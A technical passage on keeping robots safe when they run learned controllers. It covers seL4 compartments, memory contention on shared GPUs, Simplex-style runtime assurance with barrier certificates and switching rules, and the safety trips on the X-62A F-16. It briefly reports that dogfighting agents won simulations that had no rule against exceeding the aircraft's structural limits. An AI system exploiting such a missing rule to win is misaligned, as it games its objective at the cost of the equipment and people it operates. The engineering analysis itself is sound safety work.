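seL4 gained time budgets later than memory protection, and the proofs have followed in the same order. The release notes of seL4 (2026) for July record a completed correctness proof of the version with budgets for 64-bit RISC-V processors, while the proof for 64-bit Arm is still under way. Many robot computers use Arm chips, for which *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* announces full proofs of isolation between programs, but not of time budgets.

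Restricted message channels determine which compartments may communicate. On the HACMS quadcopter, a small research aircraft with much the same architecture, only one component was connected to the flight computer's driver, and it forwarded a command only after checking that the command came from the ground station. The camera's virtual machine could send image data to that component but could not send anything to the driver. Such restrictions stop a faulty program from issuing commands outside its role. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the worst remaining case on the Little Bird as the camera compartment sending wrong data through its permitted channel, so the mission manager checks the data it receives.

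These barriers contain a failure but do not end it. A watchdog can restart a component when its regular signal, or heartbeat, stops, and the restart clears corrupted memory and stuck states. A restart does not help if the same input crashes the program again, and it has to finish within the fault tolerant time interval. The restarted program also needs recent data, and reloading a saved copy that already contains the error brings the error back.

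### Keeping the rest of the robot running

Separation supports graceful degradation because a part that cannot damage the others can be shut down, restarted or replaced while they run. Melchior and Smart (2004) applied this idea in *A Framework for robust mobile robot systems*. They had noticed that one failed subsystem often disabled a whole robot, although a person could often have fixed the problem by restarting software or using a second sensor. Their framework monitors each subsystem for known failures and odd behaviour, then restarts or replaces it without involving the application program or the operator.

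A replacement has to do the same job through the same interface. Wu, Morozov and Kahl (2025), in *Enhancing Resilience in Robotic Systems through Self-Awareness and Adaptive Recovery*, organise a robot's software into "skill chains", groups of components that deliver one service, such as planning an arm movement. A program at the end of each chain tests the result against several weighted measures and reports a failure if the weights of the measures that pass add up to less than a threshold. The robot can then swap in a spare component, use another chain that provides the same service, or return to an earlier checkpoint in the task.

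Wu and colleagues demonstrated the design on two industrial arms that picked up and placed objects. When the main motion planner on one arm failed to find a path, the software called a different planner. They report no failure rates, so the demonstration shows that the parts work together but not how often recovery succeeds. The weighted total can also accept a path that fails the collision test. For example, if avoiding collisions has a weight of 0.3 and the threshold is 0.7, a path that fails only that test still passes.

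When a whole computer fails, the robot may have no spare hardware for the software that ran on it. Carmakers face the same problem, and Weiss, Weichslgartner and colleagues, in *Fail-Operational Automotive Software Design Using Agent-Based Graceful Degradation*, solve it by taking resources from less important work. Each critical task has a dormant copy on another computer. The copy uses no processor time while dormant, but it reserves the processor time of a non-critical task, which must stop if the copy has to start. After a failure, the system tries to place new dormant copies so that it can survive another one.

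Weiss and colleagues tested the method in a simulated car with six computers, 25 applications and 90% of the processing capacity in use. They shut down a random computer every second. When about a quarter of the applications were critical, they usually all kept running until the fifth computer failed. The system tolerated only one loss if it made no new copies after each failure, and none if it had no copies at all. Critical tasks can occupy at most half of the processing capacity if each needs an equal reserve elsewhere. The simulated computers failed by going silent, which is easy to detect from the missing heartbeats. A computer that kept sending heartbeats along with wrong results would have kept its tasks.

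### A learned component inside a compartment

A neural network benefits from these barriers as much as any other program. It usually runs on a large stack of unverified software, including drivers and numerical libraries, which can crash, corrupt memory or take too long. If the network crashes in its own compartment, the robot loses only that network's service. Collins Aerospace (2025) reported a first integration of seL4 with its RapidEdge mission software, which includes avoidance and other autonomous behaviours and connects to the aircraft's autopilot over a network.

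That connection is a permitted channel, and the kernel does not check whether the messages sent through it are correct. If a learned detector misses a pallet and reports a clear path, the message comes from the right compartment and breaks no rule, so the robot drives into the pallet. The kernel would also let through OpenVLA's valid numbers for a failed grasp.

HACMS deliberately checked who had sent a command and whether it was well formed, but not whether it was wise. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give any command, including one that destroys the aircraft, because limiting what a legitimate military operator may do would have been a mistake. That is reasonable for a human operator, but a learned policy's most likely failure is to send an unwise command, so a robot also needs something that checks whether a command is wise before carrying it out. Separation still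 matters because it protects this check from crashes and overruns in the policy's own software.

### Slow memory and shared graphics processors

Large networks can also delay other programs without exceeding their budget of processor time. On many robot computers, the main processor shares memory with the graphics processor, which runs the networks. Generating one word or part of a word with a mid-sized language model can require reading 15 gigabytes from that memory. The graphics processor issues thousands of memory requests at once, so the main processor's few requests have to wait.

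*Ripple* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) measured the effect on an NVIDIA DGX Spark, a small computer of this kind. Typical robot tasks, such as mapping nearby obstacles and judging distance from two cameras, took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long when a language model ran at the same time as when they ran alone. The tasks did not slow down in the same test on a server whose graphics processor had its own memory.

Guaranteeing a task processor time does not solve this. If slow memory makes the task take 2.5 times as long, a 10-millisecond budget covers only 4 milliseconds of normal work. With the same slowdown, an obstacle map update that normally takes 40 milliseconds takes 100, and a robot driving at 2 metres per second travels 20 centimetres during the update instead of 8.

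The learned component can also slow down. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of networks on robot hardware, cites empirical studies in which memory contention alone slowed diffusion policies, a common type of learned policy, from about 30 frames a second to between 6 and 12 under realistic sensor load.

Dividing a graphics processor between programs only partly isolates them if they still share memory. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, compared the methods NVIDIA offers. Some data-centre chips can split both their processing units and their memory between programs. The method available on NVIDIA's small Jetson computers, which many robots use, splits only the processing units. *Mosaic* (2026) reports that two test programs ran 1.3 and 2 times slower because of memory contention, although each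 had its own processing units.

Software can limit the traffic instead. *ROSGuard* (Altonaga Puente, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2025) does this for programs on the main processor of a Jetson AGX Orin. A controller on its own processor core tracks how much data each non-critical program moves. If a program exceeds its allowance, the controller pauses it until the next interval. The controller reacted in under 200 microseconds when the programs reported their own traffic, and in under 100 when it read the traffic counters itself. Reading the counters directly is also safer, since a faulty program may stop reporting.

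The DGX Spark has no counters for its shared memory, so Zhang and Ma worked from deadlines. A network reads a known amount of data for each of its layers, and their scheduler learns how much each gigabyte delays a given robot task. In simplified form,

data allowance = (deadline − time the task needs alone) ÷ delay per gigabyte.

Suppose a task has a deadline of 60 milliseconds, takes 40 milliseconds when run alone, and slows by 4 milliseconds for each gigabyte the language model reads. The model can then read 5 gigabytes while the task runs. That is about a third of what it needs for one step, so the scheduler runs some of its layers and holds back the rest. Pausing the whole model during robot tasks worked badly, because each pause took effect only after the model finished its current pass. In one test, the worst-affected task still missed 84.8% of its deadlines. With the layer-by-layer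 method, every task met the target of missing no more than 2% of its deadlines in all the settings tested.

A 2% limit still allows a task that runs ten times a second to miss a deadline every five seconds on average. The method also relies on the program running the network to pause on command, and work already sent to the graphics processor cannot be recalled. Zhang and Ma have shown how to keep a properly working network from delaying other tasks, which is easier than containing a faulty one.

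### When one network replaces the modules

All of these methods assume that the robot's software is divided into modules. In a conventional design, a perception module turns images into a list of objects, a planning module turns the list into a path, and a control module turns the path into motor commands. An end-to-end network turns images directly into commands, and training adjusts everything in between. One advantage is that the network can learn to use details that a list of objects leaves out. If the list records only position and speed, for example, the planner has no information about whether a pedestrian is looking at a phone.

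End-to-end networks give engineers fewer places to check for faults. When perception and planning are separate, engineers can compare the list of detected objects with a second sensor's readings and test whether the planned path crosses an obstacle. In an end-to-end network, the same information is spread over thousands of numbers with no agreed meaning, and retraining may change what they represent. A monitor can still examine the input images and output commands, but it can't distinguish a bad command caused by a missed object from one caused by a poor plan.

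Replacing a component becomes harder for the same reason. Wu and colleagues could switch planners because both accepted the same request and returned a path. If an end-to-end network stops recognising obstacles in fog, engineers cannot substitute a radar detector and keep the network's planning, because the network has no point where they could insert the radar's list of obstacles. They can only restart or replace the whole network, so operating with reduced function requires a second complete controller.

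Supporters of end-to-end designs reply that designers can train extra output layers to show which objects the network has recognised, the free space around the robot or its planned path. How much this helps depends on whether the network computes the command from those outputs. If the list of objects comes from a side branch, it can correctly include a pedestrian while the network still steers towards them, and correcting the list does not change the command. If the network must compute the command from the list alone, engineers can check and replace the list as before, but the network again loses any information the list leaves out.

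Some designs fall between these extremes. Zhong and colleagues' walking controller, for example, uses its fault estimator's readable output together with its other inputs. Even a side branch can be useful to a safety layer. If its output shows free space where a lidar detects a wall, the robot has good reason to slow down before anyone knows whether the command was wrong.

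## The Simplex architecture: switching from a complex controller to a simple one

A robot that checks a learned policy's commands needs a rule for overruling them and a safe alternative, and the Simplex architecture provides both. Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s for control software too complex to verify. It pairs a capable but unverified primary controller with a simpler backup that engineers trust, and a decision module switches between them. Simplex is a well-known form of runtime assurance, which lets an unverified component act only while a monitor can still hand control to a trusted backup.

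### Checking a result and checking a command

Sha explains the idea with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose programmers have a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify, and a slow one, bubble sort, that they have proved correct. They can use the fast program safely if they check its output. One pass through the list shows whether the items are in order. A small verified routine lets the fast program rearrange items but not add, delete or change them, and a timer limits how long it can run. If the check fails or the time runs out, bubble sort sorts the list instead, so the final answer is always correct, whatever errors the fast program contains.

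A robot's commands rarely allow such a check. It is easy to test whether a list is in order, but whether a robot should steer three degrees to the left depends on where it is going and what the people around it do next. Sha therefore proposes the easier check of whether the backup controller could still keep the robot safe after the robot has carried out the command. The decision module rejects any command that might make this impossible and gives the rest "the benefit of doubt", even though some of them may be wrong.

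This suits learned policies, because nobody has to write down what a good command looks like. It also means that Simplex can keep an incompetent policy from causing a collision but cannot make it finish its task. For example, when OpenVLA's gripper closes without grasping the object, the arm can still stop safely, so a decision module that guards against collisions would not intervene.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of flight conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

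Sha lists three properties engineers must verify. Protection means that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the backup or the software that switches to it. Timeliness means that the backup runs when it has to. Fault tolerance means that the backup works correctly despite every fault the designers assumed could happen. Compartments and time budgets like those of seL4 can provide protection and timeliness, but fault tolerance also depends on how the robot moves.

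### The region from which the backup can recover

*A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, by Yang, Islam and colleagues, defines the switching rule in terms of the robot's state, such as its position and speed. The recoverable region is the set of states from which the backup controller could take over and keep the robot safe indefinitely. A robot that is 4 metres from a wall and needs 6 metres to stop has left this region, even though it has not hit anything yet.

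The decision module checks the robot at intervals, so each check must cover the time until the next. The module leaves the primary controller in charge only if the robot cannot reach an unsafe state before the next check and is certain to be in a recoverable state at that check. Otherwise it switches to the backup immediately. If the robot starts in a recoverable state, it will therefore be in one at every check, and the backup can always take over in time.

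Engineers find the region with three main methods, which they often combine. One uses a Lyapunov function, which gives each state a number that works like the height of a ball in a bowl. The number is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and never rises while the backup is in control. A robot that starts below a given value therefore stays below it, so engineers look for the largest value below which every state is safe. For a robot following a path, the number might combine the squares of its distance from the path and its heading error. Seto and Sha published the earliest such method for Simplex in 1999. It is quick to compute, but it applies to linear systems, whose response is proportional to the command, and its oval region can leave out many recoverable states.

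A barrier certificate needs no target state. It is a function that is positive in every unsafe state, zero or negative in every starting state, and unable to rise while the backup is in control. The robot therefore cannot cross from the negative side to the positive side. For a robot at distance *d* from a wall, with speed *v* and braking deceleration *b*, a simple choice is

*B* = *v*²/(2*b*) − *d*,

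the distance the robot needs to stop minus the distance it has. While the robot brakes, both distances shrink at the same rate, so *B* stays constant. If *B* is zero or less when braking begins, the robot stops in time.

For more complicated systems, software has to search for a suitable function, and numerical errors can make its answer wrong. Yang and colleagues therefore checked each certificate with a separate theorem-proving program. The search can also produce a region that is smaller than necessary. In their example, a car approaches a stop sign at position 11.3. The smallest margin that worked was 1.3, so the calculation treated the sign as if it were at 10.

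Reachability analysis calculates every state the robot could reach under the permitted commands and disturbances. It can handle complicated systems, but it overestimates this set to avoid missing any states, and the overestimate tends to grow with the length of time analysed. The computation also tends to grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Yang and colleagues use barrier certificates to find the recoverable region, which has no time limit, and reachability analysis only for the short period until the next check.

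### A robot driving towards a wall

Suppose a robot is moving towards a wall at 6 metres per second and can brake at 3 metres per second squared. It needs 6² ÷ (2 × 3) = 6 metres to stop. If the decision module waited until the wall was 6 metres away to switch controllers, the robot could hit the wall, because it keeps moving between checks and the primary controller might speed it up.

If the primary controller can accelerate the robot at *a* and the checks are *T* seconds apart, the backup must take over at a distance of

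*vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*).

The first two terms are the distance the robot covers at full acceleration before the next check, and the last is the braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The table uses an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared.

| Situation | Travel before next check | Speed at next check | Braking distance | Switching distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
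| Check every 0.1 s | 0.61 m | 6.2 m/s | 6.41 m | 7.02 m |
| Check every 0.3 s | 1.89 m | 6.6 m/s | 7.26 m | 9.15 m |
| Check every 0.1 s, brakes at half force | 0.61 m | 6.2 m/s | 12.81 m | 13.42 m |

With frequent checks, the robot has to switch at about 7.0 metres. Checking a third as often raises this to about 9.2 metres, so a slow decision module leaves the primary controller with more than 2 metres less space to operate in.

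If the brakes lose half their force, the backup needs to take over about 13.4 metres from the wall. But the decision module still uses the old braking figure, so it does not switch to the backup until the wall is 7.0 metres away. The backup then brakes as hard as it can, and the robot hits the wall at about 3.9 metres per second. The software has behaved as its designers proved it would, but their proof assumed full braking force.

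### RSimplex: when the machine itself changes

Yang and colleagues state that Simplex is not intended to tolerate hardware failures. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) extends the architecture to handle some of these failures. It adds an uncertainty monitor, which compares the machine's actual motion with the motion a model predicts from the commands the machine received. A filter removes rapid fluctuations from the difference. If the remaining difference is larger than a healthy machine could produce, the decision logic switches to the backup controller, even if the state still looks safe.

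The monitor uses the commands the machine received, so bad commands alone do not set it off. When Wang and colleagues made the primary controller send random commands in a simulation, the monitor stayed below its threshold, and the ordinary switching rule handled the fault. The system can therefore distinguish a damaged machine from faulty software. The backup also uses an estimate of the disturbance to compensate for it, and the designers shrink the recoverable region to allow for the remaining error.

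Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated aircraft whose pitching motion suddenly changed. In 5,000 runs with different starting states and failure times, it detected the change within 0.2 seconds in 99.9% of cases. It missed a disturbance that oscillated too fast to pass through the filter. The ordinary rule would still have switched to the backup when the aircraft reached the edge of its safe region, but the aircraft would have taken much longer to settle.

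The guarantee covers only disturbances within limits that the designers know in advance, and it assumes that no sensor or actuator fails. Extra friction from a damaged wheel could fall within those limits. The guarantee would not cover brakes that have lost half their force, because a backup controller cannot restore the lost force. Comparing predicted and actual motion might reveal the weak brakes, but only after the robot had used them.

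The robot could instead test its brakes at low speed before starting work and use the measured braking force in the switching rule. It could then degrade gracefully, either by switching to the simple controller at 13.4 metres or by limiting its speed to about 4.2 metres per second and keeping the original switching distance of 7.0 metres.

### Returning control to a neural network

In the original Simplex design, the backup stayed in control until a person re-enabled the primary controller. That makes sense after a software crash, but if the primary controller is a neural network that makes occasional mistakes, the first mistake would leave the backup in control for the rest of the mission. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a rule for returning control to the network and a way to retrain it after a mistake.

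One Simplex system, tested on a simulated rover with 32 distance sensors and a top speed of 0.8 metres per second, pairs a neural network with a backup controller that brakes to a stop, turns to a clear direction and drives off. At full speed, the backup takes over if the network's next command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. That distance consists of 0.2 metres for braking, 0.2 metres of clearance and a centimetre for obstacles that protrude between the sensors' lines of sight. The network regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which prevents another switch for at least the next four steps.

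While the backup drives, the network keeps proposing commands, but the rover does not carry them out. A simulation predicts the effect of each command, and training penalises those that would have taken the rover out of the recoverable region. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave the network about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the backup from 1,000 random starting points. It proposed an unrecoverable command in 8 runs, down from 100 before retraining, and reached its target in 970, up from 865. The obstacles were in the same places throughout, so the result shows improvement only in a familiar setting, and the network still needed its backup there.

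A backup can protect a robot during training and still leave it with a network that depends completely on the backup, because the network is never trained on its own bad commands. In another simulation, Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a pole. In some training runs, the backup replaced each unrecoverable command with a safe one, and training used only the safe command. The resulting networks produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalized for such commands during training produced none.

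Phan and colleagues did not use the backup controller's commands as training examples for the rover. A follow-up, *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022), favors retraining the network on these commands and the results they produce, because this needs no simulation of the robot.

### SOTER: a backup for each untrusted part

A robot's software contains several components that can fail in different ways, and a single backup for all of them would be hard to verify. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents a programming language for drones in which each untrusted component can have its own backup and decision module. The paper's surveillance drone had three such pairs, one for planning routes, one for following them and one for the battery. The battery's backup lands the drone while it still has enough charge to land,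 and the drone cannot resume its mission until the charge is above 85%.

SOTER's decision module switches to the backup if any command the primary controller could send might take the drone out of the safe region within two checking periods. This leaves time for the backup to run at least once. For the robot driving towards the wall, with checks every 0.1 seconds, the module would switch at about 8.1 metres instead of 7.0. The primary controller regains control only in a smaller, inner region, where no command could take the drone out of the safe region within two periods.

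Desai and colleagues flew a simulated drone for 104 hours, over about 1,500 kilometres. The backups took over 109 times and avoided a potential failure, and the primary controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time. The drone also crashed 34 times. Each time, the decision module had switched to the backup, but the computer had not run it soon enough. They had proved the switching logic correct on the assumption that each program runs on schedule, but the ordinary operating system timers in the test did not ensure that. They expect a real-time operating system to prevent these crashes. Until someone repeats the test on one, the crashes mainly show that Sha's timeliness property needs as much attention as the switching rule.

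### Checking a plan instead of trusting the backup

For some robots, nobody can verify even the backup in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove that requirement by checking the backup's plans while the robot operates. At each step:

1. The primary controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller extends it into a complete plan that starts with this command and ends in a state the robot can keep up indefinitely, such as standing still.
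3. The decision module simulates the plan, allowing for disturbances, and stores it only if it is safe throughout.
4. The robot carries out the first command of the stored plan.

If the new plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the robot continues with the plan it stored earlier. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe whatever the two controllers produce, if it starts with a safe plan and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. A module that rejected every plan would also meet the condition on the module, but the robot might never leave its starting point. They therefore also prove that a good enough primary controller keeps full control if the module accepts every safe plan and the backup always finds a safe plan when one exists.

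This allows both controllers to be neural networks. They may fail in the same situations, but the stored plan has already passed its check and no longer depends on either of them. In a simulation of 15 F-16 aircraft crossing a circle, two aircraft collided when only the neural networks controlled them. With the plan checks, all 15 crossed and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

With this method, engineers no longer have to prove at design time that the backup is safe everywhere, but the robot's computer has to simulate a full plan before the next command is due. The simulation also needs an accurate model of the robot, because a plan that is safe only in simulation could still cause a crash.

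### Several backups on a delivery robot

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does most of the calculation in advance and gives the robot a choice of backup controllers. The wheeled robot, designed to deliver parcels, had to stay within 1 metre of its path. The backup that drove at 1 metre per second could recover from more states, while the one that drove at 1.5 metres per second usually recovered faster.

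Calculating one backup's recoverable states took about 100 minutes on a laptop. The team calculated them separately for different curvatures of the path, so on a gentle bend the decision module did not have to allow for the sharpest bend. The primary controller could act as long as at least one backup could recover from the resulting state. After a takeover, the robot could start with the slower backup and switch to the faster one as soon as it was safe.

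The researchers injected faults by reversing the primary controller's steering for three seconds. In a simulation that used the same simplified equations as the design, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from its path in 4,000 runs, although the decision module looked only one 0.05-second step ahead. With both backups available, the primary controller kept control until the robot had drifted an average of 0.44 metres from the path, slightly farther than the 0.41 and 0.39 metres with each backup alone.

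The real robot did much worse when the decision module looked only one step ahead. The table gives the combined results from circular tracks of three sizes, with each backup alone and with both together.

| How far ahead the decision module looked | Backup takeovers | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest distance from path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
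| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The design equations left out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits, so the real robot needed more warning than they predicted. Looking 0.75 seconds ahead provided enough, but the researchers found that figure by testing, not from the proof, and 70 takeovers without a violation are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4%. The three violations at 0.5 seconds all happened when both backups were available, during recoveries in which the robot switched directly to the faster one. The second backup gave the primary controller slightly more freedom, but it also added a way for recovery to fail.

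Jäger and colleagues then let a neural network drive the robot along an urban test track. The network had learned from recordings of a person driving the robot by remote control. In three runs, with the decision module looking 0.6 seconds ahead, the backups took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. The researchers did not deliberately introduce faults in these runs, so the results show that the backups rarely interfere with a fairly good network. The circular tracks are a better test of what happens with a bad one.

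### What the protection costs and what it assumes

Simplex loses some performance because its decision module often overrules commands from the primary controller that would have been safe. The module has to allow for the worst command and the worst disturbance, and the safe region it calculates is usually smaller than the true one. Desai and colleagues measured the loss on a drone flying between four points. The trip took 10 seconds with the unsafe controller alone, 14 with SOTER, and 24 with the backup alone. A designer who insisted on using only verified software would have had to use the backup alone.

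The loss can be reduced if the decision module can read the primary controller's next command, because it then does not have to assume full acceleration. A robot that holds its speed at 6 metres per second could wait until the wall was 6.6 metres away. Engineers can also improve the backup. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) describes designing backups to have the largest possible safe region and to recover within a deadline.

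*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews three related methods and describes a less obvious reason for their caution. They judge the primary controller by what would happen if the backup took over, even when the primary controller's own plan is safe. Suppose a warehouse robot is crossing an aisle as a forklift approaches. Braking now would leave the robot in the forklift's way, but driving on for another second would take it clear. A method that always tests an early switch to the backup would have stopped the robot before it entered the aisle. One of the three methods, called gatekeeper, can choose when to switch, so it could accept a plan to drive on for a second and then brake. According to the review, this can keep the primary controller in charge for substantially longer.

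A more serious objection is that the guarantee depends on a model of the robot and an estimate of its state. Desai and colleagues assume that the state estimate is accurate within known bounds, and Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers have access to the robot's full state. If the range sensor does not detect the wall, the decision module calculates that the robot is a safe distance away and never switches. Ingenuity's wrong timestamps would also have misled a decision module that used the same motion estimate.

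Engineers can respond to errors in the model by testing the real machine and adding a margin, as Jäger and colleagues did, or by measuring the error during operation, as RSimplex does. Errors in perception need an independent source of information. Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex, for example, check a learned obstacle detector against a simpler one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex as the runtime safety layer for robots that use large general-purpose models. It also recommends that perception components report when an observation is missing or too uncertain, so that the rest of the system does not treat a guess as a fact. This helps only if the component can estimate its own uncertainty correctly, and the tests of OpenVLA's confidence showed that a learned component may not.

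Switching can also disturb the robot. If the backup returns control as soon as the robot is barely safe, the primary controller may repeat its mistake, and the two can alternate many times a second. This rapid switching, called chattering, makes the motion jerky and wears out motors. Alternating between two controllers can also make the motion unstable, even if each controller is stable alone. Some designs avoid sudden changes by gradually blending the two controllers' commands.

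The usual remedy is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it away, as with the rover's distances of 0.81 and 0.41 metres. Phan and colleagues found that the exact size of this gap made little difference to the rover's behaviour. Jäger and colleagues also prevent their two backups from alternating by allowing a switch only to the backup with the shorter guaranteed recovery time. A wider gap reduces switching but keeps the robot under the slower controller for longer, so the robot loses some speed.

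## The X-62A: an F-16 flown by neural networks inside fixed limits

In a fighter jet, a sudden change of controller could cause a turn hard enough to make the pilot lose consciousness. The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Learned controllers have flown it since December 2022, always with a human safety pilot on board. If an experimental controller takes the aircraft too close to a limit, the main protection disengages the controller and hands control to the safety pilot. In 2024, researchers also used the X-62A to test a method that gradually blends a backup controller's commands with the pilot's.

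### From simulated opponents to a crewed one

The X-62A, also known as VISTA, has flown since the 1990s as an in-flight simulator, which means its computers can make it handle like a different aircraft. So test pilots were flying it with unproven control software long before anyone installed a neural network.

The first flights with learned policies, which the test programmes call agents, took place between 1 and 16 December 2022. There were 12, according to the aviation news site The Aviationist. The Air Force Research Laboratory's agents fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range, while agents from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme practised dogfighting, or close-range combat, against simulated opponents. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), four organisations supplied the ACE agents, and the team had no major problems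 but found some differences between the flights and the simulations.

The agents had learned to fight in billions of simulated runs. Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024) reports that the simulations in which agents had earlier beaten human pilots had no rule against exceeding the F-16's structural limits. An agent could therefore have won with a turn that would damage a real aircraft, so its victories were no evidence that it would fly safely. The ACE team added rules against exceeding these limits shortly before the live flights.

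In September 2023, ACE agents flew against a real F-16 with a pilot in it. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, describes a gradual build-up from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. ACE made 21 test flights. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that officials called the agents' performance good but kept the win-loss record secret.

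Later tests gave agents other tasks. Late in 2025, a Lockheed Martin agent responded to a simulated warning of a surface-to-air missile by taking evasive action without the pilot's help, according to Defense One (2026). Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) announced these tests in February 2026 and reports more than 100 test points (individual planned trials within a flight). In April 2026, agents completed 27 intercepts of a real T-38 jet over eight flights. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) states that the agent used live data from an infrared sensor for these intercepts, whereas earlier tests had used simulated target data. A real sensor can lose its target or give the wrong position for it, so these flights exposed the agents to a kind of fault that simulated data leaves out.

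### Four layers of protection

The first protection is a restricted flight envelope. An aircraft's envelope is the range of speeds, loads and attitudes in which it can fly safely. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) explain that experimental software on the X-62A may use only a smaller region inside the F-16's full envelope. The margin between them gives the safety pilot room to recover the aircraft. The agent keeps full control while it stays inside the smaller region, but it cannot use all of the F-16's performance.

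The second protection enforces the edge of that region. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that the X-62A monitors more than 200 limits. These can cover the angle at which the wings meet the air, airspeed, roll rate, control-surface movement and load factor, which is the force on the aircraft in multiples of gravity, or g. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" fully disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and transfers control to the safety pilot. The test point ends, and the pilot has an ordinary, working F-16. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that a trip is disconcerting because the situation seems to keep getting worse at first, then slowly improves.

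Safety trips don't detect what is ahead of the aircraft, so it could fly smoothly and level into a mountainside without exceeding any limit on load, roll or airspeed. The third protection, collision avoidance, addresses this risk. F-16s in normal service have an automatic ground collision avoidance system, which predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, and the pilot can then resume flying. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® AI and Autonomy* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014.

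A Pentagon statement quoted by DefenseScoop describes new methods to train and test the ACE agents' compliance with safety requirements, including air and ground collision avoidance. Compliance makes a collision less likely, but a learned rule can fail together with the rest of the agent. An independent system with authority to act does not have this weakness. In an earlier VISTA test called Have Raider, the automatic air collision avoidance system only recorded when it would have intervened, and the safety pilot was responsible for keeping the aircraft apart.

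The fourth protection is the safety pilot, who can disengage the agent at any time, for any reason. This covers hazards that no limit addresses, such as an unexpected aircraft entering the area. After disengagement, the pilot can use the F-16's full capabilities, but the aircraft no longer performs any autonomous function.

### New agents overnight, old limits

The ACE team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over its 21 flights. Aerospace America reports that engineers often made changes overnight and uploaded them while the aircraft was taxiing or in the air. They also switched between agents from different developers during the flights.

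With ordinary flight control software, a change to one part may invalidate earlier evidence that the aircraft is safe, so engineers have to recheck its safety before the next flight. The X-62A's safety trips avoid much of this work because their limits apply to the state of the aircraft, such as its load factor, and stay the same whichever network is flying. Engineers proved the trips in the late 1990s and did not change them when they upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022. Calspan, a company that helps to operate the aircraft, describes its unmodified safety systems as the ultimate protection during tests of AI.

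A bad update might therefore ruin a test point, but it should not lead to the loss of the aircraft. If retraining produced an agent that pulled too hard, the trips would disengage it more often and the flight would yield less data. Gray told The Air Current that the school rated all these tests "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally.

This reasoning applies only to dangers that the limits cover. An update that made an agent misjudge the distance to another aircraft might not cause a trip until the agent made a violent correction, and might never cause one. The method also clears an agent only for testing, not for operational use. In 2024 the school's commandant, James Valpiani, told reporters that no route existed for certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

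### Switching, latching and filtering

Hobbs and colleagues divide runtime assurance into three types by how it intervenes. Switching replaces the primary controller's command with a planned safety manoeuvre and returns control soon after the danger has passed. Latched runtime assurance also replaces the command, but keeps control until the system meets a specified condition. Filtering leaves the primary controller flying and changes its command only as much as safety requires.

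Automatic ground collision avoidance is a switching system. Hobbs and colleagues also classify the safety trips as switching, but in practice they work like a latch because the safety pilot keeps control until the crew starts another test point. As in the original Simplex design, a healthy agent that has only flown close to a limit, as a fighter often must, regains control only when a person returns it.

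Many filters use a control barrier function, a number *h* that is positive when the aircraft is safe and zero at the limit. It differs from a barrier certificate, apart from the reversed sign, in that it applies to any command the filter might choose and not to one fixed backup controller. A common form of the safety condition is

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*γh*,

where *γ* is a positive number that the designer picks. For an altitude floor, *h* can be the height above the floor. With *γ* = 0.1 per second, an aircraft 1,000 metres above the floor may descend at up to 100 metres per second. At 500 metres it may descend at 50, and at the floor it may not descend at all. At every step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the command closest to the requested one that still meets the condition.

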